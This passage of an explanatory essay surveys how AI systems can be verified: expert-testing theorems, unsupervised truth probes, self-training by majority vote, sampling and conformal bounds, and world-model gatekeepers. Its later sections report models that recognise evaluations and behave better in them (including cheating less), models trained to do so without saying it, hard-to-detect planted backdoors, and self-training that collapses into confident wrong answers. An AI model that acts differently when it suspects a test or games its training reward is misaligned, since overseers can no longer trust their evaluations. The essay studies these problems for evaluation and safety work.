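The proof fails if the tester can rule out enough theories in advance. Suppose the tester knows that the outcomes are tosses of a coin whose bias never changes. The forecaster must state the probability of heads, and passes if the share of heads in a million tosses is within two percentage points of it. An expert who knows the bias will almost certainly pass, but an ignorant forecaster may not. The possible biases can be divided into 20 bands, each five points wide. Even if the forecaster chooses a number at random, there is at least one band that they will choose from no more than 5% of the time. If the true bias is in the middle of that band, they will fail at least about 95% of the time.

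The minimax argument fails here because a lottery over coins is not a coin with a fixed bias. If the adversary announces "90% heads or 10% heads, with equal chances", the true probabilities depend on an unrevealed choice, and the forecaster is not allowed to report the mixture. Pomatto proves more generally that a set of theories is testable exactly when some weighted average of them is sufficiently far from every theory in the set. If the set includes all possible theories, it also includes every average of them, so no test will work.

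*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) restricts theories less than assuming a fixed coin does. It allows theories that a forecaster could learn from data and eventually finish learning. The forecaster must name a date by which they will know enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies. An expert passes this test, and an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate it.

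Either restriction is an assumption about the environment. If the coin's bias drifts, an expert who knows this cannot submit the right forecast. The assumption is much less than a full world model, but it means the evaluation no longer depends only on the test.

Another solution is to drop the deadline. Pomatto explains this with swans. Suppose a forecaster says that each swan has a 90% chance of being white, independently of the others. The chance that the first 29 swans are all white is then less than 5%, so the tester fails the forecaster if the first 29 are white and a black one turns up later. The tester chooses a number of white swans for every other theory in the same way, so that a correct theory rarely fails. Suppose an ignorant forecaster draws from a finite list of theories, and the largest number for any theory on the list is 200. If the first 200 swans are white and the next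 is black, every theory on the list fails.

This test cannot be manipulated in the technical sense, but it would be of little use to a regulator. As long as every swan is white, the tester can never announce a pass. If the third swan is black, the forecaster passes without having shown any knowledge. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster fails on a much larger collection of sequences, where "large" has a topological meaning and does not mean probable. The proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test without this assumption. According to Foster and Vohra, a test that can fail a forecaster in finite time may still take extremely long to do so.

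These tests also require the forecasts that the forecaster would have made if events had gone differently. Shmaya proved that if the tester sees only the forecasts made along the sequence that actually occurred, an ignorant forecaster can manipulate any Borel test, even one with no deadline. Borel tests include practically any test a person could specify. An AI forecaster is easier to test this way than a human one, because a tester with a copy of the program can run it on invented histories, though the tester would still have to wait for the outcomes.

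The most practical remedy is to compare experts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, study two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. A simple test picks the one who gave the actual outcomes the higher probability. With enough data, this identifies the informed forecaster, unless the two make nearly the same forecasts. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart use a related method, *cross-calibration*, which groups days by the pair of forecasts made and checks each forecaster within each group. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the other gives 20% on many of the same days, the share of those days with rain can match at most one of them.

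An ignorant forecaster cannot prepare for a test that compares it with an informed rival, because passing depends on what the rival will say. If the ignorant forecaster knew the rival's method in advance, the rival's forecasts would be part of a known test, and the earlier theorem would apply. The tester must also know that at least one forecaster is informed. Foster and Vohra report that if none is, several ignorant forecasters can independently pass a test designed to pick out the one who knows the truth. A test changed so that they cannot all pass will sometimes fail a real expert. A panel of language models is not guaranteed to include an informed member, and models that learned the same mistakes may not even disagree.

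### Looking for truth inside a language model

Language models can output false statements even when they have learned the relevant facts, for example because they imitate common misconceptions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read a model's knowledge from its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of from its output. They had no answer key, so they looked for something in the activations that followed the same logical rules as truth.

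Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, starts by turning each question into two statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier, called a *probe*, converts the activations for each statement into a probability that it is true. Call these *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

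The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 50% would satisfy that, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

The method was more accurate than the strongest label-free alternative the researchers tested. Across five models and ten sets of questions, it averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after the researchers balanced them between the two options. (They left a sixth model out of the average because it had already trained on most of the questions.) A probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered examples in front of the questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy did not fall. But the method's formula does not determine which of its probe's two answers means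 "true", so the researchers reported whichever reading was more accurate. That requires an answer key, for the same reason that counting cannot distinguish a 90% accurate grader from a 10% accurate one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, not only by tracking truth or swapping "true" and "false". Suppose a feature *h* is 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the others, and a probe sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are zero. The probe is a perfect solution even though it detects only whether the number of letters is even. With 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide them into two groups, and each division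 satisfies the formula perfectly.

The theorem does not show that training will find a useless feature. A simple probe can represent only some features, and truth might be the easiest one for it to find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by appending "Banana" to half of the film reviews that the probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative, and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, while many probes could tell "Banana" from "Shed" every time. Probes that differed only in their random starting values sometimes found different features.

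Another experiment used a distraction more common in real texts than a final "Banana". The researchers inserted a sentence saying that somebody called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether the probes had found a representation of her belief or only detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In either case, the feature satisfied the consistency condition without tracking the review's sentiment.

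Contrast-consistent search also made much the same predictions as a standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. This suggests the consistency condition contributed little to the original results. The probes may have worked because truth was often the most prominent difference between the paired statements.

A tester could add more rules of logic to try to rule out the false solutions. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a model that predicts internet text has to keep track of what many different people believe, and the beliefs of a political group or a fictional detective can satisfy every rule a tester might add. Collin Burns has suggested that there may be so few truth-like features that someone could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there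 are too many for that. Neither side has shown how many of these features a large model contains, but even with a short list, a tester would need more information than consistency provides to pick the right one.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes *internal coherence maximization*, a later method that gets much better results by using more of what the model has already learned. It searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels that do not contradict each other, so two different answers to one sum cannot both be labelled true. The model must also be able to predict each label easily when given all the others. The score is α*P* − *I*, where *P* is the total log probability the model gives the labels when each is predicted from the others, *I* is the number of contradictions and α is a weight.

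Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, assigns the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it so that the search doesn't get stuck. The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels and compared it with the same model trained on external labels. These were correct answers for every task except Alpaca, where each label came from one human rater.

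| Task | Supplied labels | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Predicting the gender of a blog's author | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

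People got only about 60% on the last task, so the method can bring out abilities that human labellers lack. The researchers also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, another Claude model scored this assistant's replies as highly as those of an assistant trained with professional human labels. Its scores were higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code.

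Logical consistency explains only part of these results. On the misconceptions task, accuracy fell only moderately when the researchers removed the consistency rule. On the task of choosing replies, removing it usually led the search to give every example the same label, which made the labels easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the more important component. This component depends on the pretrained model, which has learned from text how people use the words "true" and "helpful". That also explains how the method can usually identify which label means "true", even when all the starting labels are wrong.

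They also designed a task that the method should fail. The method had to choose the better of two poems, and the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to guess this preference, and the method did no better than chance. Labels based on ordinary poetic quality would have been just as coherent.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most noticeable feature, about half the examples were true, and every question had an answer the model could find. They built data sets without these advantages and tried several methods on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They replaced internal coherence maximization with a procedure that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels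 examples using its own previous labels. An earlier comparison had found that the two methods produce similarly accurate labels.

On political statements, most of the methods sorted the claims by whether they leaned left or right, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. On mathematics problems, performance dropped when the prompt said that somebody agreed with one of the solutions. A test on malicious computer commands used training examples that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, since a real collection would probably contain few attacks or none. Another test mixed mathematics with political value judgements to see whether a method would be confident only where a definite answer existed. Every existing method tested did significantly worse on these data sets than on ordinary ones, and none was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding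 labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly.

### Training a model to agree with itself

The theory of expert testing assumes a forecaster who wants to pass. The same problem can arise with a language model even if the model doesn't want anything, because training that rewards passing a test will favour whatever passes, including answers that have nothing to do with the truth.

The simplest example, described in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), is training by majority vote. A model answers each question several times. The procedure treats the most common answer as correct and uses reinforcement learning to reward the responses that match it. This should help as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single response.

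A model can become more accurate while losing knowledge. Suppose there are 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model never gives the right answer to the other 40 questions. Before training, someone who checked several of its responses to one of those questions could have found the right answer among them.

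*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is true. In the example, agreement with the majority rises from 56% to 100%, so the reward ends at its maximum on every question and can't be used to tell the 60 questions from the 40.

Training can also make a model worse overall. A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward, just as a constant system passes every invariance test. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports something close to this in models trained on mathematics. After training collapsed, a model kept writing orderly reasoning but consistently put an incorrect final answer in the answer box. Its scores on other kinds of task barely changed, so an evaluator who checked only those scores or skimmed the reasoning could easily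 have missed the failure.

How often this happens depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except one eventually developed problems during training. When a small general-purpose Qwen model trained on science, its majority-vote reward rose sharply, and then its performance fell. The exception, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, remained stable when it trained on mathematics with majority votes, but it collapsed after about 200 steps when the researchers rewarded it for confidence instead.

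*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is an open question when such training works. Some studies found real gains, while others found that the model lost correct answers or reinforced its own preferences. Some of the apparent gains may have come from test questions in the training data. A rise in accuracy during self-training is therefore weak evidence that agreement is a good substitute for an answer key, unless researchers can rule out these other explanations.

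### When the most coherent answers are the true ones

Internal coherence maximization does nearly as well as training on the correct labels, even though so many sets of answers are consistent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It defines the *coherence* of a set of answers as the log of the joint probability that a model gives them, with each answer predicted from the ones before it. This is stricter than coherence under logic and the probability axioms, because it also measures how well the answers fit what the model learned in pretraining.

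A set of answers is coherent in this sense if it is short to describe given what the model already knows. If the model has learned mostly from accurate text, true answers should be easy to describe because a few general facts predict many of them, while random errors would each need a separate description. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the supervision was already in the model's pretraining text.

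Their theorem concerns learning from unlabelled questions together with *N* labelled ones. It starts from a standard kind of bound, in which a set of answers is guaranteed to be about as accurate on new questions as on the labelled ones, minus a penalty. If the model gives that set of answers a probability of *P*, and the guarantee is to hold with probability 1 − δ, the penalty is

√((2 log₂(1/*P*) + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*).

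Suppose *P* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ is 5%. The penalty is then about 32 percentage points with 1,000 labelled questions and about 10 with 10,000. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that penalize long descriptions, the one with the best worst-case guarantee uses the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available in practice.

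This is a good reply to the claim that coherence can never be evidence of truth. But the bound needs labels, because the penalty grows without limit as *N* falls towards zero. For training with no labels, Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when the method should work. The guarantee also depends on how closely the model's probabilities match the process that generates the true answers, which internal consistency cannot establish. For example, astrologers agree closely about which traits belong to which star sign, so labels that mark all their claims as true might be very easy for a model to predict.

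The assumption that truth is the easiest pattern for the model to find is most plausible for subjects such as school mathematics, where the training text contains many correct examples and the mistakes do not form a consistent alternative. It is less plausible where a political outlook or a popular error predicts people's answers better than the facts do, and it fails for facts the model never learned. People can check the assumption on questions they can answer, but the methods are meant for questions nobody can answer, where the tester has to assume it still holds.

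## Guarantees from random sampling and what breaks them after the test

A tester who picks cases at random from those a system will face can estimate its failure rate without understanding the system or the subject. Pollsters infer the views of a country from a few thousand people in the same way. Unlike a consistency check, a random sample with trusted verdicts can support a positive conclusion about the system, but only for cases like those in the sample.

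### Zero failures in *n* trials

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n* and lower when *p* is higher. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

For 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.1%. That still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses, and popular chatbots answer far more than a million questions a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. One failure in *n* trials raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

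"95% confidence" means that the procedure would mislead at most 5% of the time. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials with no failures, and so passing. If a developer tests 20 such versions and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 trials are 30 questions in 100 wordings each, and the system handles all wordings of a question alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%. The checker must also recognize failures. If the checker misses half of them, the limit doubles.

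Under these conditions, the bound is hard to cheat. A program that has memorized the answers to a published test can get a perfect score without being able to answer anything else, but memorizing those answers doesn't help if the tester draws new cases after the developer has finished the program.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a system's single answer into a list that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a model scores how badly each possible diagnosis fits a photograph of skin. The tester collects 99 photographs with known diagnoses, called *calibration cases*, and records the score the model gave the right diagnosis in each.

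To allow a 10% error rate, the tester takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as a threshold. For the next patient, the method lists every diagnosis that scores at or below it. The list misses the right diagnosis only if that diagnosis's score is among the ten highest of the 100 scores, counting the new patient's. If the new patient is like the other 99, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so the chance of a miss is 10%.

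This argument does not depend on how the model works or what causes skin disease. It holds even if the model's scores are random numbers, although the lists would then contain about 90% of all possible diagnoses and be useless to a doctor. A better model gives shorter lists with the same guarantee.

The 10% is an average over patients. If one patient in seven is a child, the lists could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of adults and only 60% of children. The tester can set a separate threshold for children if there are enough calibration cases from them. The 10% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, a threshold's true success rate varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

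### Combining expert labels with machine labels

Language models can grade far more answers than experts can, but they make mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of trusted labels to correct a large number of machine labels.

Suppose an AI grader marks 100,000 of a chatbot's answers and calls 8% of them harmful. Experts then label another 1,000 answers, drawn in the same way, and the grader marks those too. The experts find 30 harmful answers that the grader passed and 20 harmless answers that it called harmful. The grader's count is therefore too low by 10 in 1,000, or one percentage point, and the corrected estimate is 9%. In general,

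estimate = average machine label on the large sample + average of (expert label − machine label) on the small sample.

In the example, the combined method's 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. The experts' 1,000 labels alone would give a margin of about 1.8 points, and matching the combined method would take about 600 more expert labels. If the grader were little better than chance, the correction would be so noisy that this version of the method would do worse than the experts' labels alone.

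The methods that estimate accuracy without an answer key fail when graders share mistakes. This method works even if the grader shares all of the chatbot's blind spots, because the experts' labels directly measure the effect of those blind spots. But the labels have to be right, and the method helps little with very rare failures. If the experts find no grader mistakes in 1,000 answers, the grader could still pass up to 300 harmful answers in 100,000 under the 3/*n* bound.

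### When use differs from the test

Conformal prediction requires *exchangeability*, the assumption that shuffling the test cases and later cases together would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one unchanging population satisfy it. The other two methods usually assume such draws, and their conclusions hold after the test only if the later cases come from the same population.

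When the populations differ, the guarantee weakens by a known amount. The *total variation distance* δ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of cases. The cases on which a system fails are one such set. Its probability in use can therefore exceed its probability in the test by at most δ:

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in the test + δ.

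Suppose 80% of the test questions are in English and 20% in Spanish, while in use 70% are in English, 20% in Spanish and 10% in Portuguese. If the English and Spanish questions are otherwise alike in the test and in use, δ is 10%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 10.1%. The system would come close to that limit if it failed on every Portuguese question. Likewise, the chance that the conformal list contains the right diagnosis falls by at most δ.

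For agents, small differences can add up. If each step in use differs from the matching step in the test by a distance of 0.1%, a 100-step task can differ by nearly 10%.

Nobody can calculate δ from the test transcript, because the transcript contains no cases from use. Any value for δ is a claim about the environment, since it depends on which questions people will ask, how often they will ask them, and whether the right answers will change. A chatbot that recommends a drug may be right during the test and wrong on the same question a month later, after a regulator withdraws the drug.

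Comparing test cases with records from real use can show that δ is large. On an equal mix of the two, the best accuracy a classifier can reach in telling them apart is (1 + δ)/2. A classifier that is right 60% of the time therefore shows that δ is at least 20%, apart from sampling error. If a classifier does no better than chance, a better one might still find a difference, so this check, too, can't show that δ is small. It also covers only cases that have already occurred.

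Many evaluations of advanced AI do not sample tasks from actual use. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers look for dangerous capabilities by giving a model simpler *proxy tasks* and treating failure on them as evidence that the model is safe to release. This reasoning assumes that the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, that a model must succeed at the proxy to succeed at the dangerous task, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. The paper argues that many such assumptions cannot currently be justified well, especially for systems that act on their own, and that regulators should make developers publish and defend them. Sampling more proxy tasks would not make any of these three assumptions more likely to be true.

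### Methods for data that shift

A tester who knows how the mix of cases will change can reweight the test. If 2% of the test questions were in Portuguese and 10% of real ones are, each Portuguese question in the test counts five times. If no kind of case is more than *w* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *w* times the tested rate. With *w* = 5, a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. The total-variation bound would give 8.1%, so knowing the ratio gives a much tighter limit when failures are rare.

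A version of conformal prediction uses the same weights. But the weights are claims about the environment, and no weight can correct for a kind of case the test left out. Reweighting by language also assumes that the Portuguese questions in the test resemble the ones people really ask.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no knowledge of how the cases will change. It adjusts the threshold after every case. If α_t is the error rate that the method aims for on case *t*, the next one is

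α_t₊₁ = α_t + γ(0.1 − *m*_t),

where *m*_t is 1 if the list missed the right answer and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the steps. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.009, which makes the next list longer. A success raises it by 0.001. When the target is zero or less, the method lists every possible answer and cannot miss. When it is one or more, the method lists nothing and must miss. The target therefore never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1, which forces the misses and successes to balance. Starting from a target of 0.1, the method makes between 910 and 1,010 misses in 10,000 cases, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

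This guarantee covers only the long-run average. The method could succeed with 900 patients in a row and then, when a new disease arrives, miss more than 100 in a row. It could not protect anyone from a single disastrous error. A method that listed every diagnosis for nine patients and none for the tenth would also have the right average, much as an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated. The method also needs the correct diagnosis after each case, which doctors may not know for months.

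The most direct remedy is to keep sampling after release. If experts check a random sample of real cases every week, they can estimate that week's failure rate without knowing δ. They still need an assumption to predict the following week's rate. The method also works only for failures that people can notice and tolerate.

### Systems that can tell a test from use

An ordinary program is unlikely to reach the worst case in the total-variation bound, because its failures would have to fall mainly on inputs that are more common in use than in the test. A system that recognizes tests and behaves better in them would fail in this way. Taking more samples would not help, because they would only show how the system behaves during tests.

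The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

The figure does not show that the model could tell the test from real use. A model may raise the question and conclude that the task is real, and it may raise it just as often when the task is real. What matters for the guarantee is the difference between test and use. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, and suppose that its failure rate depends only on whether it does. Then

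failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = (*s* in the test − *s* in use) × (failure rate without suspicion − failure rate with suspicion).

Suppose the model never fails when it suspects a test and fails 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 20% of real ones, it fails in 0.2% of test cases and 4% of real ones. If it suspects a test equally often in both, it fails equally often in both, and the test result is a fair estimate of the real failure rate for as long as the model stays that suspicious in real use.

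A different measurement suggests that models can distinguish the two fairly well. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* cites figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which mentioned being in a test about 21% of the time. When the model saw a test transcript next to one from real use, it picked out the test 79% of the time. If the pairs were random draws from the two populations, this puts a lower limit on δ. Two distributions at distance δ have a share 1 − δ in common. With probability (1 − δ)², both transcripts come from the common part, and the model can only guess. Its accuracy is therefore at most

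1 − (1 − δ)²/2.

An accuracy of 79% requires the total-variation distance δ to be at least 35%, which makes the bound nearly worthless even after millions of clean trials. The model might still behave just as well in use, because it could detect the difference without changing its behavior.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this property *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic scored Mythos 5.2 using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, these readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

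Two experiments measured the effect on behaviour and got different results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. peralice also became less sure of the post's original title, which described Fable 5.2 as "Very, Very Paranoid".

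Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The models had to decide what to do when they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing what it was testing changed their performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

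The two results may be compatible, because the line in the cheating experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The OpenAI study is good evidence against the assumption that a model will always look safer in a test it recognizes. Exchangeability still fails, however, since the models behaved differently in the two settings. That difference made these evaluations too pessimistic, but the sampling argument does not guarantee that it will do so for the next model.

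A model can behave differently in tests without mentioning the test, so checking for mentions is not enough. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, which are optional notes in code, more often in tests than in use. After they removed every detected mention of the test from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model, the same method left a gap of 65 points. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that the difference can persist without mentions of the test, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

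Stronger models may need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the UK institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

The tester can make a test harder to recognize by replaying real inputs. This works well for a single question, because the system receives exactly what a user once sent. It works less well for an agent, because as soon as the agent does something the original system did not, the tester has to invent the reply of a website, a colleague or a bank, and the invented reply may reveal that this is a test.

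Deliberate sabotage is even harder to find. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no practical amount of querying will reveal.

### Estimating rare failures from the model's weights

The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate the probability of catastrophic failures before one occurs. It wants to calculate this probability from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

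Suppose a toy model adds up its inputs with fixed weights and fails if the total is more than five standard deviations above its mean. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the total is also normally distributed, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 3.5 million. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate this directly, but a tester who tries random inputs would typically need millions of trials to see one failure.

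Real networks have many layers, and their calculations are not simple sums. For one basic type of network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output on normally distributed inputs by working out each layer's statistical properties from those of the layer before. It is more efficient than sampling when averaged over networks with random weights. Training adds structure that random networks lack, so ARC also hopes to record that structure and use it in the estimate. An ARC member says this part of the work is full of "half-baked thoughts" and that the researchers don't fully understand even one nontrivial example.

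The calculation also needs a description of the inputs. In the toy case, suppose the inputs vary 20% more in use than described. The threshold is then only about 4.2 standard deviations above average, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 65,000, roughly 54 times higher than calculated. An error that would hardly affect an estimate of the model's average behaviour can make an estimate of its rarest failures badly wrong.

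ARC accepts that analyzing a model can't reveal how often people ask for help with homework or relationships, so someone has to measure this. ARC considers sampling safe here because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool testers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. This distinction is reasonable for homework questions but weaker for inputs from attackers, who look for cases that a sample of ordinary use would miss. ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs, though it now sees them as a series of definite technical problems.

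## Guarantees that cannot do without a world model

Sampling works only if somebody can tell which outputs are failures. A reader can check a sum from the output alone, but whether medical advice is a failure depends on what happens to the patient afterwards. A verifier that reads only a test transcript provably cannot rule out harm to patients.

### Two worlds with the same transcript

Suppose a system tells patients with a certain infection to take two tablets a day. In one world, each tablet contains 10 mg of the drug, as labeled, and the advice cures them. In the other, a factory mistake has put 100 mg in each tablet, and the same advice poisons them. No information about the mistake reaches the system, so any test of it produces the same transcript in both worlds.

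Let *V* be a verifier that reads a transcript *t* and returns "approve" or "reject". Since *t* is the same in both worlds, so is *V*(*t*). *V* therefore either approves a harmful system in the world with the faulty tablets or rejects a safe system in the other world.

Randomizing does not help. If *V* approves with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability *p* in the world with the faulty tablets and with probability 1 − *p* in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds *V* is wrong at least half the time.

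A longer test does not help either, because extra questions, graders and consistency checks only add outputs that are the same in both worlds. Reading the system's weights also does not help, because the same program can run in both. The weights do carry traces of the training data, and so of the world, but a verifier who treats them as evidence about the tablets is assuming that the factory still works as it did when someone collected the data.

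Each way around the proof gives up one of its premises. For example, the proof assumes that the specification concerns what happens to patients. Under a specification about outputs, such as "never recommend more than two tablets a day", the system is acceptable in both worlds, and a verifier that approves it makes no mistake. But the system still poisons patients in the world with the faulty tablets. The proofs about matrix products, secret salaries and permitted actions all use specifications about outputs.

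A regulator could also reject every system, but only by no longer counting the rejection of a safe system as an error. That may be the right policy for a product with little benefit, but here it denies people a cure for their infection.

The proof also assumes that the transcript contains only inputs and outputs. A clinical trial records what happens to patients, who would recover in one world and fall ill in the other, so the transcripts would differ. The result applies to later patients only if they and their tablets resemble those in the trial, which is an assumption about the environment. Running a trial also means accepting any harm it causes, so this method cannot be used for disasters that must not happen even once.

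The remaining option is to rule out the world with the faulty tablets, perhaps because an inspector tests every batch. The verifier can then rely on a statement such as "no tablet contains more than 10 mg, and 20 mg a day does not harm these patients", which is a very small world model. The proof therefore shows that a guarantee about effects needs some information about the environment, but not that the verifier needs a simulation of the human body.

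### A worked gatekeeper

Dalrymple and colleagues argue for world models on similar grounds. A guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice needs a very detailed model, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the reader and the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box system. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm might be enough for a weak system, but a system that optimizes hard against the measure will tend to find cases where the measure doesn't match the harm.

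They also cite bridge building as a precedent. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is fair for machines when engineers understand their physics, but no theory of how people respond to advice is nearly as good as the theory of how steel responds to loads.

A *gatekeeper* uses a world model to predict the effects of each action that an AI system proposes, and blocks any action whose predicted risk of harm exceeds a set bound. Suppose the bound is 0.3% and the system proposes prescribing a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The gatekeeper's information does not establish whether the patient's kidneys are healthy, so its model gives each possibility a probability.

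| Patient's kidneys | Probability | Risk from 10 mg | Risk from 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 95% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Impaired | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Overall predicted risk | | 0.10% | 0.50% |

The last row gives the average risk, weighted by the probability of each case. For 20 mg, it is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 0.50%. The gatekeeper therefore allows 10 mg and blocks 20 mg. If a blood test then shows that the kidneys are healthy, the predicted risk of 20 mg drops to 0.1% and the gatekeeper allows it. The gatekeeper needs no information about how the AI system chose the dose.

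But the bound holds only within the model. Let *b* be the bound and ε the probability that the model is wrong about an action in a way that matters. Harm can happen although the model is right, which has a probability of at most *b*, or it can happen because the model is wrong. So

probability of harm ≤ *b* + ε.

With a bound of 0.3% and a 2% chance that the model is wrong, the limit is 2.3%. Tightening the bound to 0.001% would lower the limit only to about 2%, and the gatekeeper would block both doses. Once the bound is much smaller than the chance that the model is wrong, lowering the limit much further requires improving the model.

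The model's errors also add up over a long plan, as small differences between test and use do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% and the plan has 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

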